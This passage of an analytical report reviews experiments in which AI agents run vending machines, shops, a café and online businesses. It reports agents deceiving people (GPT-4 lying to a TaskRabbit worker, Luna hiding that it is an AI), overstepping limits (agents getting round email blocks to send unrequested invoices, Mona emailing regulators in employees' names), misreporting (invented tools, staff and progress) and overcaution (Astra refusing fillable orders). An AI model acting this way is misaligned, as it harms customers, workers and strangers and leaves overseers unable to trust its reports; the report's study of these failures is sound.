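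The most ambitious claim is that agents will hire and pay one another. Software with a wallet can send very small payments at any hour, so an agent that needed a translation could buy one from another agent for a few cents. Virtuals has since built a system for such transactions. Analysts at Tiger Research argue that Virtuals is moving from token fees, which made it "a crypto business in the plain sense", towards funding robotics firms and supplying shared tools for agents and robots.

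Even if they are right, their argument supports one common currency rather than 17,000. Two agents can settle a bill in VIRTUAL, or in a token that tracks the dollar, without either having its own token. Figures for total trade among agents can also mislead, since two agents that each pay the other $10 a hundred times produce $2,000 of transactions and no net income.

Carchidi criticized most of these projects as memecoins with slightly more serious branding, and the evidence from 2024 and 2025 mostly supports him. GOAT's price rose when people believed a false story about it, and the bot could not have spent any of the proceeds. The agent does not appear in the bonding curve. Carchidi thinks a token might deserve investors' attention if use of the agent's services created demand for the token and outsiders could follow the money the agent handled. He names Virtuals' pay-per-request model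 as the most serviceable attempt so far.

That model works only if somebody wants the service. In a review updated on 7 October 2026, Coin Bureau, a crypto education site, found credible infrastructure for agents that trade with each other, but judged that lasting demand for their services was still less established than the business of launching tokens. Most people who had paid for an agent so far hoped to resell its token.

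## First real customers: vending machines and public agents, 2025

In 2025 agents began selling products, mostly snacks and soft drinks, to people who wanted them. Gains on the GAIA test since AutoGPT had shown that the models were good enough to try, and researchers could keep one working for thousands of messages. Researchers also wanted to know whether an AI system could acquire money and computing power by itself, a question older than AutoGPT.

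### The GPT-4 test of 2023

OpenAI had let outsiders examine that question before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, connected early versions of the model to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC tested the model on separate parts of the job, such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs.

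ARC found the model ineffective at the task as a whole. The finding was preliminary because the testers could not train the model further for the task and did not have the version OpenAI later released.

One TaskRabbit trial became far better known than that result. The model hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals' longer account, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had. The prompt supplied the TaskRabbit account, the false name "Mary" and a debit card with $250 on it, and it stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and had to hire someone who could. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher did the typing and clicking. When the model proposed handing a puzzle to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced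 that line with a hint to go back to the worker.

The model wrote the excuse about eyesight itself. By the time it had reviewed and tipped the worker and gone back to enter the last answer, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the trial. The model had spent about $29 and earned nothing.

### Vending-Bench

Two years later, Backlund and Petersson built a test in which an agent's only task was to earn money. They chose a vending machine business because each part of it is easy, so an agent that fails is probably unable to manage all the parts together for long. They also noted that AI must acquire capital both to run useful businesses and in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

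The agent had $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It could search the web, email wholesalers, and check its storage and bank balance. A second program did the work a person would do at the machine, with tools for filling it, setting prices and collecting the cash. A formula generated customers' purchases, using a reference price, usual sales and an elasticity that GPT-4o chose for each product. Elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. For example, if ten cans a day sell at a reference price of $2 and each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.5%, raising the price to $2.20 cuts sales by 15% to 8.5 cans. If a can costs $1, the daily profit still rises slightly, from $10 to $10.20. The software then adjusted sales for the weather, the season and the day of the week, and the agent had to infer all this from what it sold.

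Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, and used about 25 million tokens. Selected results follow, with one human player for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
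| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

Average net worth makes the best models look more successful than they were because it counts unsold stock. Only one of ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more cash than the original $500. In its run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

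Most failures began when a wholesaler's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. The second program returned an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem, but the models treated it as a disaster. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet run declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When reminded to carry on, it insisted that the business no longer existed. Because the clock moved only when the agent used a tool, it was charged no more fees after it stopped working, and the $476 it had left is the model's lowest final score. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced that a supplier had kept its $272.50, demanded $30,926.50 and gave him one second to pay. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked the stock only once, before they came.

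Backlund and Petersson expected memory limits to explain some of this but found little evidence that they did. The day an agent's 30,000-token memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and agents with more memory did worse. Removing the daily fee did not raise sales either. Without it, GPT-4o mini often waited for the next day.

A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its score is the money in the account at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests that other researchers have since built around online stores and a supermarket, and introduces its own for vending businesses with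 several sites.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic opened an AI-run shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike customers simulated by a formula, these customers could ask for discounts, argue with the agent, mislead it or request things no programmer had thought of. The agent could run out of money by being too generous. Its account balance measured its success, so nobody had to rank its answers for believability, as judges had for Smallville.

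The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. According to the prompt, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes in part, Claudius had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and could have people at Andon Labs restock the shop for an hourly fee. It could also set prices, exchange messages with customers and Andon Labs, search the web, and keep notes.

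Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items, but it ran the shop poorly. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though the cans cost $15 online. For a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. After one employee jokingly ordered a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Anthropic's chart shows that the shop lost money and that the cubes caused the steepest fall in its value, but the accompanying text doesn't state the total loss.

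Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item sells at a loss unless the shop has marked it up by at least a third. For example, a snack that costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $2.50 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

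From 31 March to 1 April, Claudius also wrote as if it were a person. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which the security staff explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Afterward it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

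Outsiders can't easily tell how much the prompt affected the agent's behavior. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who has built similar agents, noted in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that Anthropic had not released the full prompt and that a few words in a prompt can make a model behave strangely. His caution applies more to the blazer episode than to the losses, which had many ordinary causes.

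### How often people stepped in

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, an average of roughly $2,000 per machine and $28 per customer. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

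The company doesn't count these interventions, but it describes several routine ones. A person completed every purchase, and staff processed refunds by hand. Reviewers stopped an email in which an agent, acting for a customer who claimed to have $1 million, tried to license algorithms from MIT. Staff and friendly customers also reminded agents that they were supposed to make money, and Andon Labs found these reminders effective.

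These checks prevented some ruinous trades. One customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not tell apart two users with the same name, but no order went through because a person had to place it. Another agent ran a "Happy Hour" during which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the promotion's orders would have cost $493,345 to fill and brought in $40. It messaged Andon Labs for guidance, and the orders were canceled.

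Staff were also a bottleneck. When they took more than half an hour to handle some refunds, an agent that managed other agents wrote pages about a "nuclear" payment crisis and stopped using its tools productively.

Several agents invented things to satisfy customers. One running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when a staff member questioned it, supplied the tool's name and inputs. An agent running on a smaller OpenAI model named four members of a pricing team that it did not have, although it had written in an earlier draft in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names.

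Andon Labs chose which transcripts to publish, and its setting was unusually hostile, since people tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site. It is also a start-up that sells mainly to researchers, as Petersson explains in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, so finding failures is part of its business. Its judgement that the agents weren't ready to run businesses alone is still convincing, because people had to rescue them from trades that no shopkeeper would have considered.

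### The second phase

Anthropic reported on the office shop again on 18 December, in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, and Claudius now also had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Much else had changed too:

- Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, look up records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering.
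- New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.
- A third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

Anthropic names the compulsory checks, which led to higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times, as one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but their effect can't be isolated because several changes overlapped and Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout. Some improvements also had nothing to do with software. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes, and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A cleaner test would have run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

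The effect of the chief executive, Cash, is easier to judge, and it was poor. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses. In one message it put the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and a $15,000 target at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

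Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, under which whichever side lost on the price would pay the other the difference. Cash had drawn up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, when another employee told the agents that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered to hire a staff member as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters there found their own ways to get free goods. Neither agent could make a payment without a person.

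Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". By then Andon Labs had moved on to a shop and a café with human employees. Shortly before that interview, about 25 Fortune journalists had tried a newer agent called Vendo. It refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter from a hotel. But it lost track of several orders when many arrived at once, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the deadline. Petersson acknowledged that Vendo worked well on one task at a time but struggled with a hundred. Claudius, the vending machine's agent, had an easier job because its shop was small and its customers had lost interest in breaking it.

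### Agents with an audience

Unlike the office vending machines, the AI Village was open for anyone to watch. The nonprofit Sage Future launched it in the spring of 2025 with backing from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. Four agents, each with an internet-connected computer, shared a chat room with human visitors and tried to raise as much money as possible for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium over 30 days, running about two hours a day, which comes to about $33 an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, setting up the fundraising page and a Twitter account. Other agents wrote documents that nobody used, and Reddit suspended one of them for being a bot. Visitors helped, but they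 also diverted agents into watching cat videos and teaching maths in Spanish.

The organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much stronger models, which made websites, a video and a quiz but raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, blames a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors. The organisers had closed the chat to people, and an AI fundraiser was no longer new. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. The total raised reflected the size of the audience at least as much as the agents' ability, so Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment and does not treat the two years as a controlled comparison.

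For his experiment, Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, in June 2025 with two AI co-founders and three AI employees, and made a podcast about it, *Shell Game*. His technical adviser, the Stanford student Matty Bohacek, helped him connect commercial services so that the agents could use email, Slack and the phone, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Shell Game* and Clearer Thinking. Each agent's memory was a document that logged everything it had done. When Ratliff asked the chief executive, Kyle Law, about Kyle's past, the model invented a Stanford degree and two earlier start-ups. The software saved the answer, and Kyle repeated it from then on, much as a mistaken conclusion could persist in a Smallville character's memory stream.

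The agents also made up progress, including user tests that never took place. When Ratliff joked on Slack about a company retreat, they kept planning it until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit, according to Tangermann in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*. They hired a human intern but struggled to supervise her, partly because they forgot what they had asked her to do. Still, after three months they had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that watches videos for people who are about to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff says he wrote none of the code, though Tangermann notes that it is unclear how much he guided the agents. By early 2026 thousands of people had used the app. Kyle had pitched it to investors but raised no money, and Ratliff told Scientific American in *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*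 that this put HurumoAI level with many AI start-ups run by people.

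## Shops, cafés and start-ups run by agents, 2026

By the spring of 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy a test. The company said that leading models could run one at a profit by the end of 2025, according to a Japanese summary, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). Some commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News doubted this, recalling that customers at a newspaper office had persuaded the agent running a vending machine to give away its stock. Andon Labs went ahead with larger businesses that had rent to pay and staff to manage. In the same year a second company, Bottleneck Labs, gave agents bank accounts and computers and let them start their own businesses.

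### Andon Market, San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop at 2102 Union Street, in the Cow Hollow district, and handed it to an agent called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and instructed it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It monitored the shop through security cameras.

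The shop opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires. Luna had advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, but it failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day (SFist, 2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, thought this unlikely.

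Thirteen days after the opening, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* appeared in Luna's name, replying to sceptics on Hacker News. It lists what the agent could use: the bank account, purchasing, stock and sales records, email, Slack, a phone system, the website, and the staff schedule. The agent could not open accounts on sites like Hacker News. When a tool broke or it needed a new one, it turned to "the Board", evidently the people at Andon Labs. According to the post, nobody had approved that week's orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance.

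A commenter had requested logs separating human decisions from the agent's, but the post contained a description instead, which is weak evidence, particularly from this agent. Moneywise reports that Luna explained in a phone interview with NBC why it stocked a certain brand of tea, then admitted by email minutes later that the shop sold no tea.

By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon and compared the stock to white-elephant Christmas gifts. To buy a can of Olipop, a soda, he had to order it by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The clerk standing beside him was not allowed to take the money. The reporter also wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

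The shop lost $40,000 in about five and a half months, or roughly $240 a day. At that rate, the remaining money would last until about May 2027, little more than a third of the way through the lease. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from 2 December, shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and that the shop's screen displays an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. If this is the balance, losses have risen to more than $400 a day since September. If it is total sales since April, the shop has taken in about $107 a day.

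Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store, "and then there's an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracked deliveries and dealt with suppliers. When it told him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignored the message to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. It also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager, mainly because it was flexible about time off.

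### The first dismissal

One of Carson's colleagues was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and sometimes the shop stayed shut for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had dropped out of its memory. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took the matter no further. The employee also bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on another occasion Luna told the employee to "STOP" before a second trip to the store, because nobody else was there to mind the shop.

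In August, staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna then proposed a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment.

Andon Labs said this was the first time, as far as it knew, that an AI boss had fired a person. That overstates Luna's role, since people prompted, checked and carried out its recommendation. Barmann thought the people behind the project had led the agent to its decision. Luna also put up with the lateness for a surprisingly long time, and Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He still worried about later models, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals, and he told *Inc.* that people might not want to live in a future where ruthless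 models can fire them.

Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An ordinary company with human directors holds the lease and the contracts, which settles the ownership question that Bayern and LoPucki argued about. Because Luna cannot really dismiss the staff, the shop provides little evidence of how an AI employer would treat people if it could.

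Reports conflict on how the staff feel. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting", whereas Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* describes satisfied employees. There are only a handful of staff, so one unhappy person could account for the difference. Moneywise reports that Luna updated the staff handbook after security cameras showed an employee using a smartphone during a quiet spell. A human manager might do the same, but probably would not watch the footage all day.

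### Andon Café, Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its second shop, a café, on 18 April in Stockholm's Vasastan district. The agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Hanna Petersson, of the company's technical staff, told the Associated Press that Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them (Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*).

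Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with bakeries, and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. Human baristas made the coffee and took Mona's instructions over Slack. Mona handled the paperwork well but was poor at purchasing. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ones. The staff put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame", according to the company's own account, quoted in Willison (2026).

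*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson blamed the context window. Once an old order is no longer in the window, she explained, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* confirms that Andon Labs uses sliding windows, which drop the oldest text. This explains the surplus napkins well, and perhaps also the attendance policy that Luna forgot, but not the eggs. Mona apparently never had correct information about the kitchen, or did not use it, so a larger memory would not have helped. Requiring a check of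 the stockroom and the equipment list before each order might have prevented both faults, much as compulsory checks had helped the vending-machine agent in Anthropic's office.

By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Part of that spending was the one-off cost of opening, as its backers pointed out. The sales are more discouraging. In its first two weeks the café took 44,000 Swedish kronor, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* converts to about $4,660, or $330 a day. If the two sales figures count the same things, the café took about $100 a day over the next ten days or so. One possible explanation is that the first customers came to look at the AI.

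In September Andon Labs was still reporting losses at both shops, according to technews, and blamed high rents and the wages of human staff. The company thought both shops had improved noticeably with each better model, and expected them to make money eventually. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, told the Associated Press that workers like him were safe and that "the ones who should be worried" were middle managers.

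### Bottleneck Labs: "Make as much money as you can"

Unlike the two shops, Bottleneck Labs' business had no premises to attract passers-by, and its agent had much less supervision. In the first trial, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent named Saul ran for 24 hours on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had administrator's rights on its own Mac mini, an email address, $350, and an existing iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

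Saul began sensibly by taking stock of the cash, users and subscriptions. It found real improvements to make in the app's code but concluded that finding users mattered more. Browser problems then kept it from posting on Reddit, and it could not log in to the advertising accounts. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, a fault Bottleneck Labs admitted it had not tested for. The web browser once used up the computer's memory and froze the run for three hours, and nothing in the record indicates that the agent noticed the cause.

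Saul set up a campaign on a testing service, at $99.50 for 50 testers, and offered the testers an incentive to pay for the app, in effect paying them to become customers. It repeatedly emailed people who had tried early versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting at $4.99 a year and ending with the app free.

Saul had more success when it wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts said yes, and when a bot check blocked the agent, he agreed to post the message himself.

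The day ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 in the account, $99.50 less than at the start, which was exactly the price of the testers. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* puts the total loss at $447, so the other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model. Saul's 1,129 tool calls used 320.7 million prompt tokens, or about 284,000 per call, most of them repeated history.

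In August 2026 Bottleneck Labs repeated the test with seven models for 72 hours, and described the set-up in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each agent had a Mac mini, web search, $300 in a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a company that processes online payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each agent had to invent a business rather than take over an existing one.

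The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid inspections of public software projects. It wrote free reports on other people's code, emailed the owners, and hit its email provider's sending limit. It bought a subscription to a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. Then it found that Stripe emails the customer whenever a business issues an invoice. The agent sent 50 invoices to strangers who had ordered nothing, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and settled on calling it "a legitimate sales action".

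An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 decided to sell rewritten CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News threads where people had advertised for work, and emailed the job seekers repeatedly. One publicly complained of getting about three messages a day. When its email provider cut it off, this agent also turned to Stripe invoices and sent $81 worth, bringing the two agents' invoices to a total of $12,431.

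Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs when it learned what was happening, and voided every invoice. Across the seven agents, the experiment produced 2,797 emails, 11 genuine visitors and no revenue, apart from $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. The accounts lost about $360 in total. Running the models cost another $2,800, or $400 per agent, even though almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the three days. The agent running on Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours straight.

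These runs are small and each model got only one attempt, so they are no basis for ranking Alibaba's model below Meta's. One agent also slept for 40 hours, which left it less time to misbehave. But the evidence for what happened is better than for most experiments of this kind, because Bottleneck Labs published the complete records of messages, tool calls and reasoning. They show that the invoices resulted from a series of small steps, each a way around the last obstacle. The prompt set no limits on method, and the email providers' blocks and the lack of replies were not treated as reasons to stop.

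The test arguably invited this behavior, because no sensible employer would give a new salesman a bank account, unlimited email and the single instruction to make money fast. Even so, most human salesmen would have known without being told that people don't owe money for work they never ordered.

### Pion, the platform behind the shops

Andon Labs runs its businesses on software called Pion, which it opened to outsiders in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion keeps agents running indefinitely and connects them to email, a phone, a bank account, a web browser and secure computers for running code. A user can hand over an existing company or just an idea for one.

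According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs has a lead agent act as chief executive, while sub-agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Luna's phone system, for instance, is a separate agent or service called Wren. This division keeps phone calls and delivery notes from filling the lead agent's context window, but it is a less reliable way to supervise agents, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's vending-machine business had shown.

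According to technews, Andon Labs released Pion because the company could never run enough businesses by itself to learn how agents fail in each trade. Andon Labs concedes that large numbers of unattended AI businesses would lead to more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring therefore has to come first. The technews writer found the monitoring plans still rather abstract, and pointed out that a tool able to run a business unattended could also automate fraud, and that Andon Labs would not limit its users to researchers forever.

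### MMM-Bench: fifteen companies in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published the Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, a contest that ran on Pion. Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create sub-agents. The runs began on 30 November and lasted 77 hours.

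*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes rules that would have ended the Bottleneck Labs businesses on the first day. The rules banned cold outreach, meaning unrequested messages to strangers, and required easy refunds and delivery in less than 24 hours. The product also had to be something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the revenue and loss for each, and the table shows the totals by model. The spending column is total revenue plus total loss, divided by five.

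| | Sales | Revenue | Average spending | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |
| An agent that does nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything, though the last row would have beaten it. Astra had calculated that the most profitable strategy was to do nothing. Andon Labs thought this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新浪财经's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report. The conclusion was nonetheless correct for these 77 hours, since each of the other businesses would have done better to keep its money.

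Astra also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it refused orders it could have filled, including one involving a Santa actor who was available in time. It would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a contest that allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon handled tasks itself that the other two passed to a person, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to invent a birth date because that would be "a false statement about identity". The ranking does not reflect any of this, though an owner choosing a manager would surely want to know it.

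### What the ranking leaves out

Every sale in MMM-Bench came from advertisements on Google. An advertised business makes money on a click when

(share of clicks that become sales) × (income per sale) > (cost per click)

Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, so its 11 sales, worth about $63 each, took about 650 clicks. If all of the $1,711 it spent across the five businesses went on advertising, each click cost about $2.64 and earned $1.08, and Fable would have had to convert 4.2% of clicks to break even. Faisal gives about 4% as the usual rate for businesses run by people, so a competent person with the same products and advertisements might also have roughly broken even over the three days. Some of the money went on other things, so clicks cost less than this estimate and a person's chances would have been a little better.

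Three days is also too short for spending to pay off. Suppose a business spends $300 in its first week finding out which advertisement works, and then earns $100 a week. If the contest stops after 77 hours, the business looks like the worst of the group. If it continues, the business overtakes the agent that did nothing in the fifth week, and is more than $2,000 ahead after half a year. A contest that ends in the first week counts the cost of learning but not the later earnings, so the agents that learned least rank highest.

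The leaderboard also leaves out the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. If each of the 15 businesses used $400 of computing, as the Bottleneck Labs agents did, the total would have been $6,000, more than twice the $2,742 they lost on paper. That is a rough guess, because the models and prices differ, but even half that amount would be larger than the recorded losses. Including it could well have widened Astra's lead, if doing less also meant computing less.

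30 November was Cyber Monday, when online shops advertise heavily and clicks tend to cost more. The Christmas season also increased the number of sales but added very little revenue. Santa Picked Up, one of Fable's businesses, made four of the 12 sales, but it and a translation service together earned only $44. Fable's energy reports for builders earned $316 and its funeral programmes $338.

Five businesses per model are too few to tell which of the top two models, Astra and Fable, is better. The funeral programmes alone lost $503, half of Fable's total. Astra's average was $113 ahead of Fable's, with a standard error of about $88, so five different business ideas could easily have reversed the order. Astra's lead over Neon is more secure, at $167 with a standard error of about $54.

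Despite its faults, the contest exposes a problem that simulations had hidden. The models could build the website or fill the shelves quite well, but they could not attract many customers, a problem many human founders share. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* uses a formula to send customers to the machine every day, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 at the end of its simulated year. Real customers have to hear of a business and then trust it enough to pay. Saul could not find a place to advertise, the agents in the second Bottleneck Labs trial attracted 11 visitors, and Andon Market is often empty despite being on a good street.

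### Who knew they were dealing with an AI

Luna did not always tell the people it interviewed for jobs that it was an AI. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it withheld this when it judged that disclosing it would hurt its chances of hiring them. Andon Labs itself reported this as one of the faults the experiment was meant to uncover.

The applicants' pay was never at risk, since Andon Labs was the real employer, but they lost the chance to refuse to work for an AI. Somebody deciding whether to take a job would want to know that the boss is a program that may watch the cameras all day and forget its own rules. Luna's reason for not telling them makes the omission worse, because it withheld the fact where it expected the applicant to care. The prompt could easily have included an instruction to disclose it in every interview, although Luna's trouble with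 its own handbook suggests that an automatic announcement at the start of each call would be safer.

Mona went further than Luna. PYMNTS reports that in its first two weeks, Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. An applicant who doesn't know that Luna is an AI is at least speaking to the party that will manage the shop, whereas the regulators received statements that the two employees hadn't made but might have had to answer for.

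Business Today (2026) claims that most of the café's customers order their coffee without knowing that the manager is an AI. However, Agence France-Presse, in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*, describes a large screen that explains the experiment and shows the café's balance, and a phone for talking to Mona. Customers can overlook a screen, but the café did not hide the experiment, and someone who buys a coffee from a human barista has little at stake.

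### Are such tests worth it?

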